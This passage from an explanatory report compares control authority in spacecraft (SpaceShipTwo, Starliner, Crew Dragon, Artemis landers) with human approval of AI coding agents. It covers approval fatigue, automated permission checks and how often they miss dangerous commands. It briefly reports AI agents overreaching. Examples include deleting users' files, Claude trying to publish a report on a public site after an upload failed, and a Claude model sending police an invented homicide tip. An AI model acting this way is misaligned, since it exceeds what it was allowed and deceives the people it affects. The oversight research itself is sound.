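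Training is a poor substitute for a workable interlock. The NTSB cited the US Defense Department's order of preference for dealing with a hazard, which is to change the design, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and only then rely on training and procedures. Scaled had relied on training and procedures. Virgin Galactic later added the inhibitor and a spoken check between the two pilots, although Scaled had thought the climb too fast for a spoken check. The check should catch some errors, but the second pilot is under the same time pressure and vibration as the first.

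The astronauts' office was still right that too many protections can cause errors of their own. The NTSB advised the regulator that companies should identify each single crew task that could be catastrophic if done wrongly or at the wrong time, and find a way to reduce that danger. This advice offers a way to limit the protections. On SpaceShipTwo, a list of such tasks would have included moving the unlocking handle, which needed an interlock far more than most other cockpit controls.

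## Automated capsules and the lunar lander dispute, 2019 to 2026

NASA's human-rating rules require crews to be able to steer their spacecraft, but the two capsules NASA chose to carry astronauts to orbit after the Space Shuttle normally fly themselves. NASA waived the requirement for SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Boeing's Starliner has manual controls, and its commander used them in June 2024, when thrusters shut down near the International Space Station. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general disclosed that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about the same requirement for a harder job, landing astronauts on the Moon.

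### Crew Dragon's waiver

SpaceX first proposed to give Crew Dragon's astronauts only touchscreens, with a limited set of flight commands. NASA wanted controls more like the joysticks of earlier spacecraft. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working at SpaceX, helped broker a compromise that let the crew fly the capsule by hand through the touchscreens, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (The Silicon Graybeard, 2026).

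Doug Hurley tested those controls near the station in 2020, but Tribou reports in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* that Crew Dragon has made all its dockings with the station automatically. Because crews can steer in orbit, the waiver presumably covers other phases, such as launch and re-entry. Hurley's crewmate Bob Behnken had thought a touchscreen might be the wrong tool for those phases.

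SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) notes that SpaceX had years of experience with a cargo version of Dragon before it carried astronauts. That experience is a sensible basis for a waiver, because a long record of good flights is evidence that the automation seldom fails and so a pilot would need to intervene less often.

The record was better for some phases of flight than for others, though. The early cargo Dragons approached the station and returned to Earth automatically, but astronauts on the station caught them with a robotic arm, so they never docked. When the first crew flew in May 2020, SpaceX had made only one automatic docking, on an uncrewed test in March 2019.

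### Starliner's clock

Starliner first flew, without a crew, on December 20, 2019. Its mission clock had taken the wrong time from the rocket before launch and was about 11 hours off, so the flight software ran the steps for a different part of the mission. It kept firing the small thrusters to hold the capsule's attitude precisely and did not start the burn that should have put Starliner into a stable orbit. Controllers had trouble getting commands through by radio. By the time they had raised the orbit, too little propellant remained to reach the station, and the capsule landed two days after launch.

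Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, said on the day of the launch that astronauts aboard might have saved the docking. He was probably right, because the engines worked and an astronaut who saw that a burn was late could have started it by hand without waiting for a radio link. But he spoke before any investigation, and nobody can test what a crew would have done. Boeing could also have caught the error on the ground if it had simulated the whole flight from launch to docking instead of testing the software in separate pieces.

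Engineers found another software error while Starliner was still in orbit and corrected it before the landing. The error might have caused the service module, which held most of the thrusters, to hit the capsule after the two separated. A crew could hardly have helped, because nothing in the cabin would have looked wrong until the separation. NASA later classed the flight as a "high visibility close call" and decided to review Boeing's workplace culture before any crewed flight.

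### Five thrusters near the station

Three of the service module's thrusters failed on the next uncrewed flight, in May 2022. *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* (Berger, 2026) quotes NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that the investigations often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted the fault as unexplained. Tests before 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem.

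Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner on June 5, 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters on the service module shut off. SpaceQ (2026) reproduces the main findings of NASA's investigation report, released on February 19, 2026. Fault-detection software had switched the thrusters off, and Starliner temporarily lost six-degree-of-freedom control, the ability to move along and turn around three axes. The crew had only poor control of its pitch and yaw, and it could not dock because it could no longer move forward.

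Wilmore had taken manual control as the thrusters failed one after another. He told Berger that he had not known whether they could still return to Earth, and had thought they probably couldn't, because Starliner needed the same thrusters to point itself for the deorbit burn. He was also working out where the capsule would drift and what he would do if he lost another thruster or the radio. The capsule was slightly below the station, where objects orbit faster, so it would tend to move away.

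Controllers in Houston chose to keep Starliner near the station and try to recover its failed thrusters. Wilmore has described letting go of the controls so that the controllers could test-fire those thrusters from the ground. They recovered four of the five, and the automatic system then flew the docking.

| Who or what | Part in the approach |
|---|---|
| Fault-detection software | Switched off five thrusters |
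| Wilmore | Steered while thrusters failed, weighed docking against return, then let go for the test firings |
| Controllers in Houston | Chose to stay near the station and recovered four thrusters |
| Automatic flight system | Completed the docking |

Isaacman praised the crew and controllers and said that "flight rules were appropriately challenged." The investigators also supported the decision to continue, because they judged that backing off for another attempt or returning directly to Earth could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew at greater risk. Although they made this judgment with hindsight, their reason would hold even if the docking had failed, since every alternative relied on the same thrusters.

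This decision would have been hard to automate with fixed rules. Switching off a weak thruster is reasonable while others can replace it, but when so many are off that the craft can't move forward, a weak thruster may be better than none. Someone had to recognize that the usual response no longer made sense.

Tribou writes that Starliner's manual control helped the astronauts counter the failed thrusters. It probably helped them hold the capsule steady while the controllers worked, but it could not have completed the docking, because the pilot and the autopilot used the same thrusters. Neil Armstrong could switch to a separate set of thrusters on Gemini 8, but Wilmore had no separate set for moving forward on Starliner. An override protects against bad decisions by the automation, but it protects against broken equipment only if the person has other equipment to use.

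Wilmore had also flown by hand while thrusters were failing, so the investigators had to consider whether he had caused the failures. They concluded that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the shutdowns. The likely causes were oxidizer partly turning to vapour before it reached the thrusters, and Teflon parts in the valves deforming and restricting the flow. They also listed the demand that the guidance and control system's firing commands put on the thrusters. A pilot's commands presumably add to that demand as an autopilot's do, so although the investigators cleared Wilmore's steering in particular, heavy use of the thrusters remains a probable factor whoever ordered the firings.

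The report's recommendations include recording telemetry more often to make faults easier to detect and resolve. The Gemini 8 crew needed similar help detecting a fault in 1966, when data about a stuck thruster went to the recorders but not to the cabin.

### Bringing Starliner home empty

Wilmore and Williams expected to stay in space for 8 to 14 days. NASA kept Starliner at the station for most of a 93-day flight while engineers studied the data and ran tests on the ground, then brought it back without its crew in September 2024. The two astronauts came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

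During the descent, one crew module thruster failed, leaving only one other that could control the same axis. The investigators wrote that losing that one too "would have resulted in a loss of crew" had anyone been aboard. The automatic landing succeeded, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip. NASA was still right to leave them behind, since it could not predict how the thrusters would behave and had another capsule available.

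People on the ground made that decision well but slowly, and the report harshly criticizes how they reached it. Two NASA programs and Boeing had overlapping roles, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Some participants felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One told the investigators that arguing against the prevailing view was like "pushing a rock uphill."

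Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, argued that formally declaring a mishap soon after the docking would have made it much clearer who had authority. NASA did not declare one until February 2026, when it classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Isaacman said NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the faults.

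Wilmore and the controllers settled within minutes who was steering the spacecraft, and each knew when to hand over control, but it took most of the summer to decide who could accept the risk of the return. Control authority needs to be as clear on the ground as in a cockpit, although a crew that is safe aboard a station can wait longer for a decision.

### What Artemis II tested

NASA tested manual control in calmer conditions in April 2026, when Victor Glover steered Orion by hand near its spent rocket stage during Artemis II. The test showed pilots and engineers how the capsule handled, including its slow response in roll, which a simulator might have got wrong. It is much weaker evidence about emergencies, because Glover took over a healthy spacecraft at a planned time, with nothing else competing for his attention. Wilmore had to work out whether he could get home while flying a spacecraft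 that was failing.

### The inspector general's warning

NASA has hired two companies to build landers for Artemis, its program to return astronauts to the Moon. SpaceX is adapting its Starship, and Blue Origin is building a smaller craft called Blue Moon. On March 10, 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published an audit of both contracts.

The auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the Starship lander met "the intent" of the manual-control requirement. The wording suggests that they disagreed about how much manual control is enough, since SpaceX could hardly claim to meet the requirement with none. NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*, a later summary from May 2026, describes the issue as the crew's ability to override the automatic systems during descent, and the two sides still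 disagreed at that point.

NASA tracks the issue as a formal risk, and the auditors reported that its tracking showed a "worsening trend." They were particularly concerned that the two sides might have no solution by the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design before the company builds most of the hardware. SpaceX might then "lock in automation as the only available landing method" or have to make expensive changes late in the project. The auditors thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver to stay on schedule. According to New Space Economy, the auditors expected the review in August 2026.

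They also doubted that Crew Dragon was a good precedent, because Starship would not have the same record of flights where its crews would use it. They recommended that NASA study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the landers, and NASA agreed. A month earlier, when asked about SpaceX, Isaacman had said that NASA should examine the critical parts of a mission with the same care regardless of a contractor's past success.

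Blue Origin had not yet made "key decisions" about manual control, so nobody had objected to its controls. An undecided design is easier to change than a disputed one, but it carries a different risk, because astronauts have less time to try it out and train on it.

### SpaceX's case

SpaceX has published less about this dispute than the auditors have. Its public update in October 2025, before the audit, lists progress on the lander, including life support, a docking adapter, a landing-leg test, and navigation hardware and software, according to *SpaceX teases simplified Starship as alarms sound over Moon landing delays*. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX also said it had found a "simplified" way to fly the mission that would be faster and safer for the crew. None of this explains how much control SpaceX thinks a pilot should have.

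The best argument for SpaceX comes from its flights. On November 14, 2026, a Starship upper stage returned from 14 orbits of the Earth, slowed, turned upright and descended between two mechanical arms on its launch tower, which caught it. Greenwood (2026), in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*, calls it the first such catch after an orbital flight. The day before, the booster's engines had stopped too early during its return. The guidance system detected that the booster was out of position and steered it away from the tower, towards the Gulf of Mexico. Abandoning a bad approach is one of the things people want a pilot for, and here an automatic system did it.

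Automated landing is harder on the Moon. On Earth, SpaceX knows exactly where its tower is, keeps the ground around it clear, and can divert a vehicle to the sea. Artemis crews are to land near the lunar south pole, where slopes reach 20 degrees and some rocks are 65 feet (20 metres) across. Their lander has to find level ground or climb back to orbit.

SpaceX can also argue that astronauts would be worse at the job. In the simulations described earlier, pilots matched or beat an automatic system in only 18% of the relevant cases. A Starship pilot would also have a poor view. The cabin sits above an elevator platform about 115 feet (35 metres) from the ground, so the crew would depend heavily on cameras and other sensors to see the surface beneath the legs. If the automatic system used the same sensors, one fault could mislead both it and the crew, as a faulty horizon scanner did on Scott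 Carpenter's Mercury flight.

Those are good reasons to let the automation fly a normal landing, but weaker reasons to deny the crew a way to take over when it goes wrong, because the choice is then between a pilot and a system that has already failed.

### Why a new lander is a poor candidate for a waiver

Apollo's record helps NASA less here than it may seem to. *The Mars Tax*, a Space Review opinion piece critical of Starship, cites the auditors as saying that crews had to use backup manual controls on all six Apollo landings, but the commanders had intended to take over anyway.

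NASA's own risk limits provide a better argument. NASA accepts up to a 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of losing the crew during lunar operations, from all causes, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of automatic landings would fail and that a pilot with an override would wreck 0.2% of the good ones. The override would be worthwhile if the pilot could save more than about 20% of the landings that would otherwise fail. If the failure rate were 0.2%, the pilot would have to save nearly all of those landings, and a waiver would make sense.

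SpaceX can't demonstrate a failure rate that low before astronauts fly. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of landings fail would take about 300 successful landings in a row, and showing that fewer than 0.2% fail would take about 1,500. NASA plans for each company to make an uncrewed demonstration landing. Landings on Earth, simulations and tests of individual parts add evidence, but they can't fully reproduce the ground and light at the lunar south pole.

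The demonstration will also differ from a crewed landing more than it has to. Starship will fly without its elevator, and neither company is required to include life support or an airlock. The landers will therefore be lighter than the crewed versions and handle differently.

The Apollo commanders had no automatic landing to go by. After the demonstrations, the first Artemis crew to land will ride in a lander that has already landed on the Moon automatically at least once, but that nobody has landed there by hand. The commander may therefore be too reluctant to take over, so NASA will need to decide beforehand when the commander should do so.

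The consequences of an uncorrected failure also favour an override. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* notes that NASA would have no way to rescue a crew stranded on the surface or in space. Starship, which is 171 feet (52 metres) tall, might tip over if it landed on a slope, and NASA's limit for either lander is an 8-degree tilt. Landing on bad ground could kill the crew, whereas a pilot who wrongly rejected good ground might waste propellant or end the mission.

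### How much control would be enough

NASA could give a landing crew several kinds of authority, and they guard against different failures.

| What the crew could do | What it would guard against | Would it satisfy NASA's steering clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Order a return to orbit | A landing that is going wrong, if there is still time and propellant to leave | No |
| Move the landing point and let the computer fly there | A bad choice of ground | No |
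| Steer by hand, with the computer keeping the craft stable | Bad ground or failed guidance | Probably |

Moving the landing point is probably the most useful of these options when everything works. It uses the crew's judgement about the ground without requiring anyone to balance a craft the height of a 14-storey building, but it depends on the guidance computer. A waiver that kept this option and the power to return to orbit would be much safer than one that gave the crew no part in the landing. They would still have no way to land if guidance failed close to the ground, when it was too late to return to orbit.

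Manual steering is worth having only if the crew can practise it. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that delays to Starship might leave astronauts without enough time or suitable facilities to train on the lander's controls, and that this could increase the chance of losing the crew during the landing. In the override model, a control that SpaceX added at the last minute could have a low r and a high q, and might do more harm than good. That is a reason to settle the design early. A lack of training time would be a weak justification for a waiver if the delays had caused it.

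China is further along with this kind of training. Moon Monday reports that Chinese astronauts practise in a simulator of the Lanyue lander, which has manual controls to override an automatic touchdown, and give the engineers feedback. China aims for a landing by 2030. The simulator lets the astronauts find problems while engineers can still fix them, though it doesn't prove that Lanyue's controls are good.

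### Pressure on the decision

NASA has less bargaining power than an agency that owns its spacecraft. SpaceX said in its 2025 update, quoted by Behind the Black, that it was paying more than 90% of the Starship system's cost. It is developing the vehicle for its own purposes as well as NASA's, so it has less reason to redesign it for one customer. But NASA still decides whether to certify the lander for a crew, and the auditors described manual control as a key element of that certification. NASA has also provided the two companies with specialists in the design of manual controls, according to New Space Economy.

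The schedule favours SpaceX, because a late redesign would threaten a landing that NASA wants in 2028. The investigators of Starliner's crewed flight had just reported that schedule pressure left staff tired and less willing to trust one another. For 41 months of a five-year period, that program had been within six months of a planned launch date.

NASA gained some flexibility in February 2026, when it turned Artemis III into a test in Earth orbit and moved the first landing to Artemis IV. It also stopped reserving the first landing for SpaceX. By late October it had not chosen a lander, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that it would wait until testing showed which was the obvious choice. A company that falls short on manual control could now lose the first landing to its competitor. That threat works only if the competitor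 is ready, and Blue Origin still had much of its design to finish. *NASA'S Human Landing System* (Creech, 2026), a presentation by the manager of NASA's lander program, lists the critical design review for Blue Origin's 2028 landing among the milestones still ahead. The milestones for SpaceX include tests of refuelling, landing legs and the crew cabin, but none of manual landing, although a summary chart may leave it out.

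Artemis III should let astronauts try one lander's controls in space. EconoTimes' *NASA Plans 2027 Orion Docking Tests Ahead of Planned 2028 Moon Landing* (2026) describes a 14-day flight in 2027 on which four astronauts will dock Orion with a Blue Moon test craft and spend about two days evaluating its cabin, controls and life support. They will then dock with a Starship prototype for up to two hours but stay in Orion because, as jatan.space explains, the prototype will have no life support. Unless NASA changes that plan, nobody will have tried a Starship lander's controls in space before the mission that takes it to the Moon.

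## People approving the actions of AI agents

Users of AI agents have often had more control authority than they could use well, because their agents asked for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day and the users approved nearly everything. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published an experiment in which people refused a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made that check the default.

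### How an agent works through a task

Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user types an instruction, such as to fix a bug. The AI model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next one. It continues until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that users gave about four instructions in a typical session. Each instruction led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

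A person can hold authority at four points in this process.

| When the person steps in | What they can do | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Approve, change or reject a plan | Steps that the plan doesn't mention |
| Before an action | Answer a permission prompt, a request for approval that the agent shows first | Effects that the prompt doesn't make clear |
| During the work | Interrupt, redirect the agent or take over | Actions that finish before they react |
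| After the work | Review the result, then accept or undo it | Irreversible actions and hidden errors |

Some products offer all four, including Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how people review an agent's work. Users can often also set rules in advance that allow some actions without a prompt and block others.

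A permission prompt is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent does nothing until the person replies. Letting the agent run and interrupting it when necessary is closer to level 7. Astronauts watching a cargo spacecraft approach had minutes to object, but an agent can delete a file before its user has read the command.

### What users did in early 2026

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined the use of Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

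Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch and intervene when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that they are watching. Users who approve every action seldom need to interrupt, so interruptions should rise once the approvals stop. Experienced users still did not interrupt about ten turns in eleven, and the data don't establish whether they were paying attention. They interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded, less favorably, that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

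The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These stops let the user give input when the agent is uncertain, but they don't protect the user when it is confident and wrong. Anthropic concedes that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

The same study sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A four-turn Claude Code session has about 40 actions. If the same rate applied there, which the study did not measure, users would face about one irreversible action every three such sessions.

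The study has several other limits. It covers one company's models over a few months. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting most of the underlying data. The researchers checked some of its classifications and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting than average from the start, so experience may not have caused all of the difference. Nearly half the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result before they release it.

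Anthropic concluded that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The February data could not support or refute this conclusion because they did not show how many harmful actions the approvals had stopped.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many permission prompts that they stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

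Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off altogether.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not make the effect clear, and at least six reports involved both problems. A typical prompt shows a command that runs a script, for instance, but not which files the script will delete, so even an alert user could easily approve it. Because the researchers collected only cases of harm, their figures can't show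 how often prompts prevented it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. When deciding whether to approve an agent's request, the practitioners considered the risk and scope of the action, whether it suited the task and where the agent was running, but they scrutinized requests less when they were short of time. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because the user may simply be tired.

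### People against an automated check

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent may read files and edit those inside the project without review. A second AI model reviews almost everything else, including most commands and web requests. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. The review has a fast first stage that deliberately flags too much and a slower second stage that rechecks the flagged actions.

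When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so the user is now a backup reviewer rather than the main one.

For the August comparison, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

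Anthropic gives the totals and the number of cases where only one of the two reviewers stopped the command. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, probably because the missed commands looked less alarming. They therefore added little as a backup. Six cases are too few for a precise rate, though, and people might read prompts more carefully if they saw only a few selected ones.

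Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue and earlier findings on complacency, but fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

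Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a working company database.

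On August 14, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its main individual and team plans. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work for longer. The August article also promotes auto mode as a way to get more done, reporting that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The developer Simon Willison responded the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepted that approval fatigue is real, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

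A commercial interest is a reason to examine the set-up, but it doesn't by itself explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The set-up did put the testers at a disadvantage, because the code was not theirs. A bad approval would not have harmed them, and they had less reason to know what belonged in the project. An engineer responsible for a company's database would probably be more careful when reading a command to delete it.

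The choice of commands may have favoured the check too. "Clearly dangerous" commands should be easy for either reviewer, but Anthropic says an agent's real overreach tends to look like reasonable problem-solving. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overreach by Claude, the check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of these cases were in the sample because an employee had refused the action, so people catch real overreach at least some of the time.

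The flagged sessions are weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or their caution. The flagging could also have produced the gap. If each mode had 10 harmful sessions, but the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the share of flagged sessions that were harmful would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in automatic mode. This could happen if attempts that the check blocked also caused sessions to be flagged. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its system flagged in each mode, so the percentages don't show which mode was safer.

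The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which are the ones customers or staff are using. In its earlier account, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The recommendation makes sense only if careful reviewers catch far more than 13.6% of dangerous actions. They probably do, but the August experiment did not test careful reviewers.

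### Two independent tests

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had no company funding. The 113 participants were Americans who did not work in software, and each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

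One group approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. A second group answered prompts only for the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

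A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, but they blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

Yan's participants had nothing real at stake either, so low stakes alone can't explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. In a coding session, most prompts are harmless and many are hard to read. The kind of overreach also differed. Thirty of the 34 people who judged every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that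 item raises the share of overreach they blocked to 68%.

The automated check did much worse in another independent test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job" when colleagues had jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. More than a third of the actions were file edits, which the check does not examine, but it also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did examine.

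Ji and colleagues caution that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult. They also tested a version of the check from the spring, and Anthropic has since given it more information about the project it protects. Their result still shows that the check's performance depends heavily on whether the danger is visible in the command or depends on what the user meant.

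### Applying the override model

The override model applies here too, with p as the chance that the agent's next action is harmful. The table gives r and q for both people and automated checks.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful or unauthorised actions stopped (r) | Acceptable actions stopped (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, Anthropic's experiment | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Automated check, same commands | 89% | Not reported |
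| Automated check, Anthropic's earlier tests | 83% | 0.4% |
| Automated check, Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 19% | 19.8% |
| People judging every action, Yan | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| People judging flagged actions, Yan | 53.9% | 3.1% |

Even careless human review can be better than none, because a wrong refusal usually leads only to a retry or a question. If a wrong refusal is a hundredth as bad as a harmful action, review by Yan's first group is worthwhile only when more than about 0.1% of actions are harmful. For the check in Anthropic's earlier tests, the threshold is about 0.005%. If a wrong refusal were as bad as a harmful action, the thresholds would be about 9% and 0.5%.

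Human review looks much less useful when a check is already in place. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 actions are harmful. At the rates in the August experiment, the testers alone would miss 86 of them and the check alone would miss 11. Using both would stop less than one more harmful action than the check alone. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, and at that speed a person would need about 220 hours to read all 100,000 prompts.

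That is a strong argument against asking people to approve every command, but a much weaker one against human authority. Ji and colleagues' requests were hard for the check to judge because the command did not show whose job it would cancel, but the user would often know. Similarly, Anthropic found that most of the check's mistakes occurred when the check had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Only the user can say for certain what they agreed to. Testers in the August experiment had little chance to use such knowledge because they were working on somebody else's project.

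### Plans and single actions

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it asked them to approve, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. The difference suggests that people are still willing to refuse. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and comes up far less often than a permission prompt. It also concerns what the user wants, which the user already knows. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

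But the 39% does not measure how well people detect danger, because a user may reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm. Plans can also reassure people too much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. In their own studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

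A plan also can't cover what an agent will try when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Reading the original plan closely would not have warned the user, because Claude improvised this step after the upload failed. Approving the plan and checking the actions protect against different mistakes, so a user needs both.

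Reviewing the finished work can catch some of the remaining errors if they are visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic tests fail, but when the tests passed, they often missed the fault and were still highly confident. In interviews beforehand, one user described reading little of what the agent did unless something stopped working.

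Better displays have not yet solved the problem of people missing agents' errors. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, people working with Magentic-UI got 16 of 31 completed tasks wrong. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These studies are small, but they are a reason not to judge an oversight tool by how confident its users feel.

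The evidence better supports letting people interrupt an agent than having them approve every action. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that human oversight improved results when agents operated websites, largely because people stopped the task once the agent did something unexpected. Oversight also took more mental effort, and some people missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the screen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats interruption as one of several tools, alongside reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions, because approval of every action is "already showing strain".

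Products have been slower to combine these tools well. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. In a fairer test of human authority, people would supervise agents on their own projects. The automated check would handle routine commands and leave the owner a few plainly worded questions. The test would also need to count wrong refusals, which the August experiment did not report.

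## Which actions of AI agents need a human decision

When an automated check handles an agent's routine commands, someone has to choose which actions wait for a person. Designers have based that choice on the user's role, the consequences of the action, a fixed list of forbidden actions, or the agent's own judgement that it needs help. Most of these methods would probably have missed an incident in July 2026, when a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident.

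### Scales based on the user's role

Several researchers have adapted Sheridan and Verplank's idea of ranked levels to AI agents. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that these researchers rank agents by how well the agent performs, by the agent's role towards the user, or by the user's role towards the agent. The user's role is the most relevant to authority, because an agent's skill does not determine who may overrule it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes five roles for the user.

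| User's role | What the agent does | What brings the user in | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Acts only on command | Every action starts with the user | The user relies too much on the results |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | The user can take over at any point | A confused handover |
| Consultant | Leads the work | The agent wants expertise or a preference | The agent never asks about something the user cares about |
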